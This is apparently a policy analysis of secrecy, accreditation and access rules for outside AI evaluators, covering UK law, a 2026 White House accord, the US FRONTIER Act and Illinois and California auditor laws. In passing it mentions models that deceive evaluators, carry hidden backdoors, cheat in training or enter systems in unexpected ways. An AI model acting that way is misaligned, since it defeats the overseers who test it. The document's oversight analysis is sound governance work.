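| What the contractor discloses | Is it likely to be an offence under the 1989 Act? |
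|---|---|
| Working instructions for getting a model to write malware | Yes, if criminals would be likely to use them |
| The weights of a model that can help make a pathogen | Probably, for the same reason |
| A method that halves the cost of training | No, unless it also concerns defence or another protected subject |
| A finding that the developer ignored a failed safety test | Usually not |

The British Act happens to come close to what a secrecy law for evaluators should do. It covers the dangerous details and mostly leaves evaluators free to disclose their findings, but it does not protect commercial methods. The maximum sentence for disclosure is two years in prison. A contractor who fails to take reasonable care of a protected document can also receive up to three months, so the Act punishes some of the carelessness that American trade secret law and the German secrecy offences do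 not cover.

Ministers can impose a stricter status on individuals. If someone's work is connected with the security and intelligence services and national security requires it, a minister can serve a written notice that makes almost any unauthorised disclosure about that work a crime, even if it does no damage. The notice lasts five years and is renewable. An evaluator who worked alongside the intelligence agency GCHQ on cyber tests might receive one. These notices would be a poor basis for a general scheme, because they protect the state's secrets and not the developer's, and because the courts have refused to read a public interest defence into the Act, as in David Shayler's case.

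A new offence for commercial secrets would add more in Britain than in the United States, because English law has no general crime of trade secret theft. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information is not property under the Theft Act. Fraud law might cover an evaluator who abused a position of trust for gain. Since 2023, obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power has also been a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. But an evaluator who passed a developer's training methods to a British rival would mainly risk a civil suit.

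Britain's only national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a non-profit company that the government appointed under 2009 regulations. It assesses laboratories, inspection bodies and certifiers against international standards, much as NVLAP does for laboratories. It could accredit AI evaluators once a suitable standard exists, but it cannot create a criminal duty of secrecy or order a developer to open its systems. In a September 2025 plan, the government favoured professional certification for individual AI auditors as a first step. That is sensible while the methods are still changing, because a skilled person can adapt faster than a standard can be revised.

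Parliament has already combined accreditation with criminal penalties for disclosure in another field. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers who want to use government data and approves their projects. Disclosing personal information obtained this way without authorisation is punishable by up to two years in prison. An equivalent law for AI could let UK AISI or UKAS accredit evaluators and make it an offence for them to leak weights or training methods. However, as with the US census, public bodies already hold the records, so the scheme is not a precedent for compelling a private company to provide access.

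### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six.

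The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed on deadlines. Each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, each will announce a plan for controls to keep its models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

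Under these deadlines, an auditor who starts work on 31 December may have to wait a month for a standard to audit against, and the company will write that standard. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

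Nobody outside the companies approves the auditors. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore hire demanding evaluators and another a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and both would have met their commitments. Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from the rules she proposes, but the gap exists regardless. Another auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, less scrupulous competitors.

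The word "hire" may also affect who gets the work. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, so it is unclear whether its unpaid work at Anthropic would satisfy the commitment. If the companies take the word literally, they may turn to commercial auditors, who know how to examine controls but may have little experience testing whether a model is deceiving them.

The accord could still be a useful start. The White House could improve it by asking the companies to choose from a list of evaluators approved by NVLAP or another body, and to publish the scope of each audit. Neither step would need legislation if the companies agreed. But the accord does not itself impose a statutory duty of secrecy on the auditors, and it gives them no right to see anything the company wants to hide.

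### Dependence on goodwill

Critics object that an institute cannot fairly accredit people who criticise developers if it needs those developers' permission to see their models. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI is not independent of industry influence, because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

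Suppose CAISI accredits a small nonprofit, which then publishes a damaging report on a developer. The developer cannot revoke the accreditation, but it can tell CAISI that it is reconsidering whether to share its next model. CAISI would then have to choose between keeping the nonprofit accredited and keeping its own access to a frontier model. The developer might not need to make this threat, since METR softened some of its own criticism without being asked.

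CAISI's record does not settle the matter. In September 2025 it published a highly critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but anyone could download the models' weights, so CAISI did not risk losing access by criticizing them. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may sincerely want competent government testing, or it may prefer a friendly tester to a regulator, and the public evidence is consistent with both.

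The objection is much weaker against an accreditor that does not test models. NVLAP gets its fees from laboratories and needs nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic. The government already separates technical assessment from the accreditation decision for voting machines. NIST assesses the laboratories and recommends them to a different agency, the Election Assistance Commission, which decides whether to accredit them. CAISI's staff could help write the criteria and serve as technical assessors without making the final decision. If Congress gave CAISI a right of access, the threat to withhold the next model would also be much weaker.

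An accreditor independent of developers could still be influenced by politicians. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. The White House removed Burns within days, reportedly because of a former employer. A government that disliked certain evaluators could use accreditation to exclude them more thoroughly than any single developer could, because a refusal would count against them at every company.

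The usual safeguards are published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. NVLAP already has versions of all three, but its rules send a laboratory's appeal to the director of NIST. As long as the director also runs CAISI, an evaluator at risk of losing its accreditation after a report critical of a developer would have to appeal to the official who most needs that developer's cooperation. Congress or the Commerce Department should send those appeals to someone else, such as an administrative judge.

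## US federal bills to license evaluators and mandate access

CAISI cannot require a developer to open its models to anyone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would license private organisations and give them a right of access to the largest developers. It does not create sworn status, so an evaluator who leaked a developer's secrets would commit no new offence.

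Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills, but they are likely to start from the same text.

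### Which developers the bill covers

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. It divides developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | The computing threshold alone | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
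| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a safety framework, register with the government, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Spending is a sensible measure because a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers, so it is odd that the top tier also depends on revenue. A company that spent $30 billion on a model for its own researchers but earned $4 billion would need an auditor but not an IVO. The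 government could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

### Compliance audits and IVO assessments

The annual audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor needs no licence but must have shown that it is competent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer may ban note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to do all its reading on the developer's premises.

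A developer could pass this audit by following its framework perfectly, even if the framework is poor. The IVO's job is to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The assessment covers models that a developer uses only internally, whereas it is uncertain how far the EU's powers reach such models.

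A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the plan proved misleading, the IVO lost its independence, or its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule is well designed because it gives an IVO a strong reason to put its warnings in writing.

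An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not suppress an unfavorable draft. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The developer would also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If federal or state law officers thought it had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions. By contrast, no outsider could settle such a dispute under METR's contracts.

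The first report could arrive more than two years after the bill's enactment. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of December. If the first licence followed three months later, developers would have until the end of March 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until that September.

### Whether "systems" includes weights

A very large developer would have to give an IVO timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. This would be a large change, because Brundage and colleagues found that even the best current assessments make little use of non-public information.

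The access clause does not mention model weights, although the bill defines the term and uses it elsewhere. Section 9, which restricts state laws, lists "model weights" among the things that a state may not force a developer to show an evaluator. Courts often presume that Congress acts deliberately when it names something in one part of a law but omits it from another. A developer could therefore argue that "systems" means the computers and software around a model but not the weights.

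The opposite reading seems stronger, because weights are information and "all other information reasonably necessary" is broad enough to include them. To search for a hidden backdoor, an IVO needs the model's activations and gradients, which it can get only by running the weights. The bill also states that a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation, so its drafters apparently expected outsiders to handle models. But "reasonably necessary" limits the right. An IVO could probably insist on white-box tests on the developer's servers, but could seldom show that it needed its own copy of the weights. Adding a sentence that gives IVOs access to weights where the developer keeps them would remove the doubt.

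The developer could impose "reasonable security protocols and confidentiality requirements" if it tailored them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A rule that weights must stay on the developer's servers would easily pass that test, but a rule that no outsider may see activations probably would not. The IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its access, so that readers would know what it could not check.

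A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. For a company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum daily fine would be 1 per cent of average daily revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover, or about $1.1 billion, for refusing access to a general-purpose model. Maximum daily fines under the American bill would take about three years to reach that amount. A rich developer with something to hide might therefore pay the fines rather than grant access. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, which is harder to ignore, but the lawsuit could outlast a six-month assessment. The bill would work better if the Under Secretary could settle access disputes within days.

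### Subcontractors and imminent danger

An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organisation. Small groups such as METR and Apollo Research might take part this way, with a large auditing firm holding the licence. The subcontractor would have the same duties as the IVO, including those on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report.

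If an IVO determined that a model's poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without notice if the danger was urgent enough. Each later order would last 90 days and require a new finding.

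This duty partly solves the problem of an evaluator whose contract forbids her to warn anyone, because a confidentiality clause cannot override a statute that requires the warning. But the 72 hours would begin only when the IVO reached its determination, so a nervous IVO could delay by continuing to study the evidence. The bill is stricter with developers, whose deadline for reporting an incident begins once they know enough to reasonably believe it has happened, and the same test would suit IVOs.

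If the Secretary did nothing, the IVO would have no express right to tell the public. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not decisions not to act on a model.

### What changed from the June draft

The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

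| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs? | The director of CAISI | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Which developers need one? | Those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The very large tier |
| What may the developer impose? | Security protocols, confidentiality requirements and "access limitations" | Security protocols and confidentiality requirements |
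| Where do urgent warnings go? | To the Attorney General, within seven days | To the Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours |
| Does it protect whistleblowers? | Yes | No |
| Does it give IVOs immunity from suit? | Yes | Yes |
| When does it expire? | After three years | No expiry date |

The most useful change for evaluators is the removal of "access limitations". The clause granting access in the June draft would also have let a developer restrict it, provided that the restriction was narrowly tailored. The June draft would also have barred any government from regulating a company using information the company had given CAISI, which could have made it difficult to act on the audit reports CAISI was supposed to receive.

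Moving licensing out of CAISI reduces one conflict of interest, because the official who licensed IVOs would no longer run a testing centre that depends on developers' goodwill. It does less to limit political influence, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and the bill does not require Senate approval. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI's work, while the July bill includes no budget for licensing.

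The worst change is that the July bill has no whistleblower protection. The June draft prohibited employers from punishing employees or contractors who reported violations of federal AI law to officials, to Congress or to their managers, and no contract could waive that right. An IVO could not have fired an evaluator for such a report, but a developer could still have declined to hire the IVO again, and the draft did not protect reports of dangers that broke no law.

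### What happens to an evaluator who leaks

The bill sets no fine for an IVO or its employee if the employee copies a model's weights and sells them. The developer, however, would have to report the theft to the Under Secretary within 72 hours or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. The civil penalties in section 5, which covers independent verification, apply only to "a very large frontier developer". The June draft also fined only developers.

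Section 3(c) tells the Under Secretary to write licensing rules on conflicts of interest, corrective action, the protection of trade secrets and loss of licence, along with any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the scheme. The Under Secretary could use it to require secrecy from IVOs. But an agency cannot create a crime or a fine that Congress has not authorised, so the main sanction for breaking such a rule would be loss of the licence.

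An IVO that leaks might not lose its licence, because none of the grounds for revocation mentions leaks. The closest is failure to meet the IVO's obligations under section 5, which never directly orders an IVO to keep secrets. Section 5 lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements, and treats them as binding when it extends the IVO's duties to subcontractors. The Under Secretary could reasonably treat a leak as a breach, but the regulations should make this explicit. The licence also belongs to the organisation, so an employee who leaks has no licence to lose and could apply for a job at another IVO.

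Several other people would see a developer's secrets under the bill, and their positions differ.

| Who leaks? | Where the duty of secrecy comes from | What the bill itself threatens |
|---|---|---|
| IVO employee | The developer's confidentiality requirements | Nothing for the employee, though the IVO may lose its licence |
| Subcontractor | The same requirements, passed on by the bill | No stated penalty |
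| Compliance auditor | The developer's confidentiality requirements | Nothing, since the auditor has no licence |
| Commerce Department official | The Trade Secrets Act, with up to a year in prison | Nothing further |
| Staff of a state attorney general | State law and the rules for sending them reports | Nothing |

All of them could also face prosecution for trade secret theft if the government could prove the necessary intent. State attorneys general may choose to receive IVO reports, which the bill exempts from the federal Freedom of Information Act but not from state public records laws.

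The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce "the provisions of this section", which might cover an IVO, although the words appear under the heading "Developer violations". The only new criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison, is for wilfully breaking an emergency order. It could apply to an evaluator who knowingly helped a developer to keep running a suspended model, but it does not cover leaks. An IVO employee would risk more by lying than by leaking, because knowingly putting a false statement in a report to the Under Secretary could bring up to five years in prison under the general law on false statements to the government.

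The immunity clause could make matters worse. Under both texts, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses "arising out of" a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because one lawsuit over a disaster that nobody foresaw could bankrupt a small nonprofit. But suppose an IVO carelessly lost an access key, and a thief used it to steal a model and do $2 billion of damage to a power grid. The IVO could claim immunity by arguing that the loss arose from a catastrophic risk of the model. A court might decide that the clause protects mistaken judgements and not bad security, but the text does not make that distinction. The developer would have a stronger claim for the value of the stolen weights, because that loss comes from the theft itself.

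### What a sworn-status clause would add

Congress could close most of these gaps with a short addition to section 5. Before seeing protected material on behalf of an IVO, a subcontractor or a compliance auditor, a person would have to register with the Under Secretary and sign a declaration. It would then be a crime for that person to knowingly disclose weights, training methods or hazardous details without permission, or use them for anything other than the assessment. The duty would continue after the person changed jobs, and the Under Secretary could bar that individual from further work.

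Such a clause would matter less for persuading developers to cooperate, since the bill already compels them. It would affect access by changing which restrictions count as "narrowly tailored". Suppose a developer refused to let IVO staff study its training methods because one of them might later join a rival. The developer has a fair argument if only a contract protects its secrets, but if the staff member could go to prison for telling the rival, a total ban would be much harder to defend as narrowly tailored. A rule that keeps model weights on the developer's server would still be reasonable, because convicting someone who leaked a copy would not get it back.

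The secrecy clause would have to exempt evaluators' findings, because under the bill the developer publishes the summary of each assessment and the IVO has no express right to correct a misleading one in public. Unless Congress also restored the June draft's whistleblower protection and extended it to dangers that break no law, a criminal duty of secrecy would put evaluators at greater legal risk than an NDA does.

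### Researchers with their own questions

An IVO assesses whether a developer's safeguards are adequate against catastrophe, a question set by Congress, and has a right to only the access it needs for that purpose. The bill would give no access to a university researcher who wanted to study whether a model manipulates lonely users, or why training sometimes teaches models to cheat. A licensed IVO could not use its access to study such questions either.

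A licence would not guarantee access either, because the developer chooses which IVO to retain. However, the Under Secretary may order a licensed IVO to prepare a report in order to reproduce another's findings, and a developer must give access to "an IVO", not only to the one it hired. A group that no developer would choose might therefore gain access if the government ordered a report from it. An outside researcher could also take part through a subcontractor, but the IVO would decide what she worked on.

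The EU has gone further for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, a national regulator can approve "vetted researchers", and very large platforms must then give them data for a specific project on systemic risks. The researchers propose their own question. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also publish their results free of charge. A similar clause for AI could give an approved researcher time with an unreleased model on the developer's servers, and it would serve people whom the FRONTIER Act leaves out. A model without safeguards is more dangerous than platform data, so the vetting would need to be stricter, and it would be sensible to start with a few projects a year.

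### Who pays the evaluator

The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, but it also has the industry hire them. It leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules to regulation. Only the clause on compliance audits bars fees that depend on the auditor's findings, and the Under Secretary should extend that rule to IVOs. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator has a reason to please a client that can hire a different evaluator the next year.

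With only a handful of developers in the market, an IVO could have a strong financial reason to be lenient. As an invented example, suppose an IVO has two clients that each pay it $10 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 30 per cent chance of losing one of them. The expected cost of a harsh report is then $3 million a year. If a lenient report carries a 2 per cent chance of losing the licence, and with it both clients, its expected cost is only $400,000. The IVO would do better financially by being lenient unless its chance of losing the licence rose above 15 per cent. The Under Secretary's power to have a second IVO repeat an assessment may therefore be one of the most important in the bill, because frequent, unpredictable repeats would make leniency much riskier.

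A more direct solution is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI that would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder, it also proposes rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping". Companies rarely ask for less control over their own auditors than a bill would give them. Developers could pay the fees into a common fund, and the Under Secretary could assign the IVO for a fixed term of perhaps three years.

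The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, raises similar concerns about proposals for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of US stockbrokers, because they assume that industry will fund it. It also asks whether such a body's access would be guaranteed or left to each company's discretion. The FRONTIER Act deals well with access but only weakly with funding. It does require Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on how independent the IVOs are in practice, which would probably reveal a problem, but only some years after it began.

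Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that government staff examine each developer from the outset, perhaps with accredited private verifiers supplementing their work later. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their evaluators, and a small market would not have to support several competing firms. But the government would need far more expert staff than CAISI has had, and the White House's treatment of CAISI in 2026 is a reason not to rely on government examiners alone.

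### Weak methods

An IVO would have to certify something that nobody yet knows how to measure well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a digital rights group, notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly argues that the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist.

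The bill's definition of acceptable risk adds to the difficulty. Suppose an IVO thought a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that killed a million people. If it valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $100 billion, and the model would pass if its expected benefits were $150 billion. Many people would reject that conclusion, and no test could establish either figure confidently. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold on a much simpler question. An IVO might do better to report the evidence and its uncertainty, and let someone accountable to voters decide what risk is acceptable.

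The bill's supporters see its lack of fixed methods as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, argues that licensed IVOs can adapt as models and best practices change, whereas technical standards written into law would not. Fathom, the organisation that developed the IVO idea, welcomes a competitive market of verifiers. They are right that Congress should not write test procedures. But the company under assessment is the verifier's customer, so competition pushes verifiers to offer what that company wants.

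The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found only 18 that had posted an audit. Employers could largely decide whether the law applied to them. The FRONTIER Act avoids that mistake because its tiers depend on revenue and spending, which accountants can check. The group also worries that assessments may neglect the harms that affect people most. That concern is harder to answer because an IVO looks only at catastrophes.

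### State laws and the sponsors' replies

Section 9 would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The broader June draft would have blocked any state law specifically regulating the development of AI models.

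Under the July bill, a state could not accredit evaluators and order developers to admit them. It could probably still criminalize leaks by evaluators, because the duty not to leak would fall on the evaluator, not the developer. Such a law would be an unusual but useful complement to a federal right of access.

The sponsors reply that developers need one clear national standard instead of fifty. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, says that advice from researchers and civil society improved the bill after the first draft. Another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, concedes that the bill is "not perfect" but wants something that this Congress can pass. Their case is reasonable where federal duties are at least as strict as the state laws they replace. It is much weaker for the roughly two years before the first IVO reports would arrive, when a state's audit law might already have lapsed. Congress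 could fix this by letting state requirements continue until the federal ones took effect.

### Testing by the Energy Department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the government run the evaluations. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to join an Energy Department testing programme, some of it classified, and could not release a system unless they complied. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty for refusing to admit an IVO would be at most $1 million a day for each violation, and the penalty for breaking an emergency order could reach $10 million a day.

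The Senate bill lists model weights among the materials that the department may demand, settling a question that the House bill leaves open. Secrecy matters more as a result, because the weights would leave the developer's control. The Trade Secrets Act covers the department's own officials, but most people at its national laboratories work for contractors and are not federal employees. The department would also arrange independent outside assessments "where feasible", and the Act would apply to those assessors only if they had a federal appointment. A sworn-status clause may therefore be more urgent in this bill than in the FRONTIER Act.

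The bill's weakness would be public reporting. Developers would receive formal risk reports, but classified testing tends to keep results from everyone else. The bill would also do little for outside researchers unless the department invited them.

### Amodei's evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to put evaluators inside AI companies. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step in his plan was for companies to voluntarily admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. In November, Amodei (2026) made such evaluators one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The other four were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier.

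Amodei disagrees with the House sponsors about state law. He thinks a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to do more in most areas, a view that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also opposes weakening AI companies' liability. The FRONTIER Act does not directly conflict with that position, because its immunity covers IVOs and not developers.

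In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, was winning. This is a good reason not to let companies choose their own embedded evaluators, but not a reason to keep evaluators out. If a public body appointed the evaluators and a common fund paid them, Anthropic would have no more control over them than a bank has over its examiners.

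A sworn duty also makes the most sense for embedded evaluators. An IVO that visits twice a year can do much of its work through documents and a restricted login, but someone who spends months among a company's engineers will leave knowing a good deal about how it trains its models.

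## State laws on AI auditors in Illinois, California, Virginia and Massachusetts

In 2026, Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on outside AI auditors. Illinois requires audits, California will register auditors and recognise some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Virginia ordered a study that may lead to licensing. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluation, but the House has not. None of the three enacted laws makes it a crime for auditors to leak what they have seen.

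### Illinois requires audits but approves no auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, and the first to require them to have an independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits start a year later.

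The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

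The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. This resembles the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act more than an IVO's assessment, because nobody has to judge whether the framework is adequate. But the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the framework has to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. A careful auditor could therefore learn much about where the weights are and how well the developer guards them.

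No public body approves the auditor, so the developer decides whether its chosen auditor meets the Act's requirements. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The state Attorney General could argue afterwards that the auditor was unqualified and that the developer therefore lacked the audit the law requires, but this is a slow way to check competence. The competence test is also easy to meet on paper, since an accounting firm that has engaged a few safety researchers as consultants could claim to pass.

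The Illinois law gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under that law. It doesn't mention access to personnel or systems, which the FRONTIER Act would also give IVOs. An auditor in Illinois could probably insist on seeing security logs and internal test reports. She would have a much weaker case for querying an unreleased model herself, and hardly any case for reading its activations, because she can usually check compliance with a framework without doing either.

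In return, the developer may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets, confidential business information and cybersecurity, as well as public safety and national security. It can restrict note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or keep anything, require her to read everything on its premises, and add its own confidentiality requirements. The Act doesn't require these terms to be narrowly tailored. The auditor must describe her methods and the nature of the information she reviewed, but doesn't have to list what she was refused.

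The state has no express right to the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for access to the report get it "with redactions", and the law assigns no official to review those redactions. The developer must keep the unredacted version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from its freedom of information law, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through voluntary disclosure or an investigation.

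The auditor's duty of secrecy comes entirely from the developer's terms, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who leaks. A large developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which only the Attorney General can sue for. The whistleblower clause stops a developer from silencing a "covered employee", meaning one who works on the risk of serious safety incidents, but the rest of the clause is plainly about the developer's own workforce, not outside auditors. An auditor who found a danger could report it through the state's public channel for incidents, but the channel gives her no protection against a suit for breach of contract.

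### California's registry of auditors

California passed two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to get an audit. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

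Registration is mostly a matter of paperwork. The auditor pays an annual fee and submits:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it does audits
- any certifications it holds
- a description of itself in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains any claims it makes for the accuracy of its methods.

The agency doesn't examine the applicant's skill, and its website must state that registration is not an endorsement. A registered auditor may not audit its own work or a company in which it has a compromising interest, and its team must have the expertise for the job. Its report must describe any material gaps in its access, a useful requirement that Illinois lacks.

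California's ban on unregistered auditors covers only audits that assess internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". METR probably doesn't need to register to test whether an unreleased model can write malware, because that is a test of capability. It probably does need to register to check whether a developer follows the safety framework that California's 2025 frontier law requires, even if it works for free. An audit done only to comply with Illinois law seems to fall outside the ban, since "state law" in a California statute most naturally means California law.

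The law sets no fine for an unregistered audit. The Attorney General might treat one as an unlawful business practice, for which California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A registered auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after notice and a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

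Earlier versions of AB 1405 allowed an auditor to disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or in a few listed situations, such as answering a court order, defending itself against a suit by the client, or consulting another enrolled auditor. The Senate removed that clause in August 2026, and the final law does not replace it. The final law also omits an earlier rule that barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit. An individual may not seek a job with the developer while working on its audit, but can start there the week after the audit ends and can join a rival developer at any time.

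The loss of the secrecy clause has some benefit. The clause let an auditor answer an official inquiry but had no express exception for volunteering a warning, so an evaluator who found something alarming might have had to wait for a regulator to ask. A better clause would have kept the duty of secrecy and added that exception.

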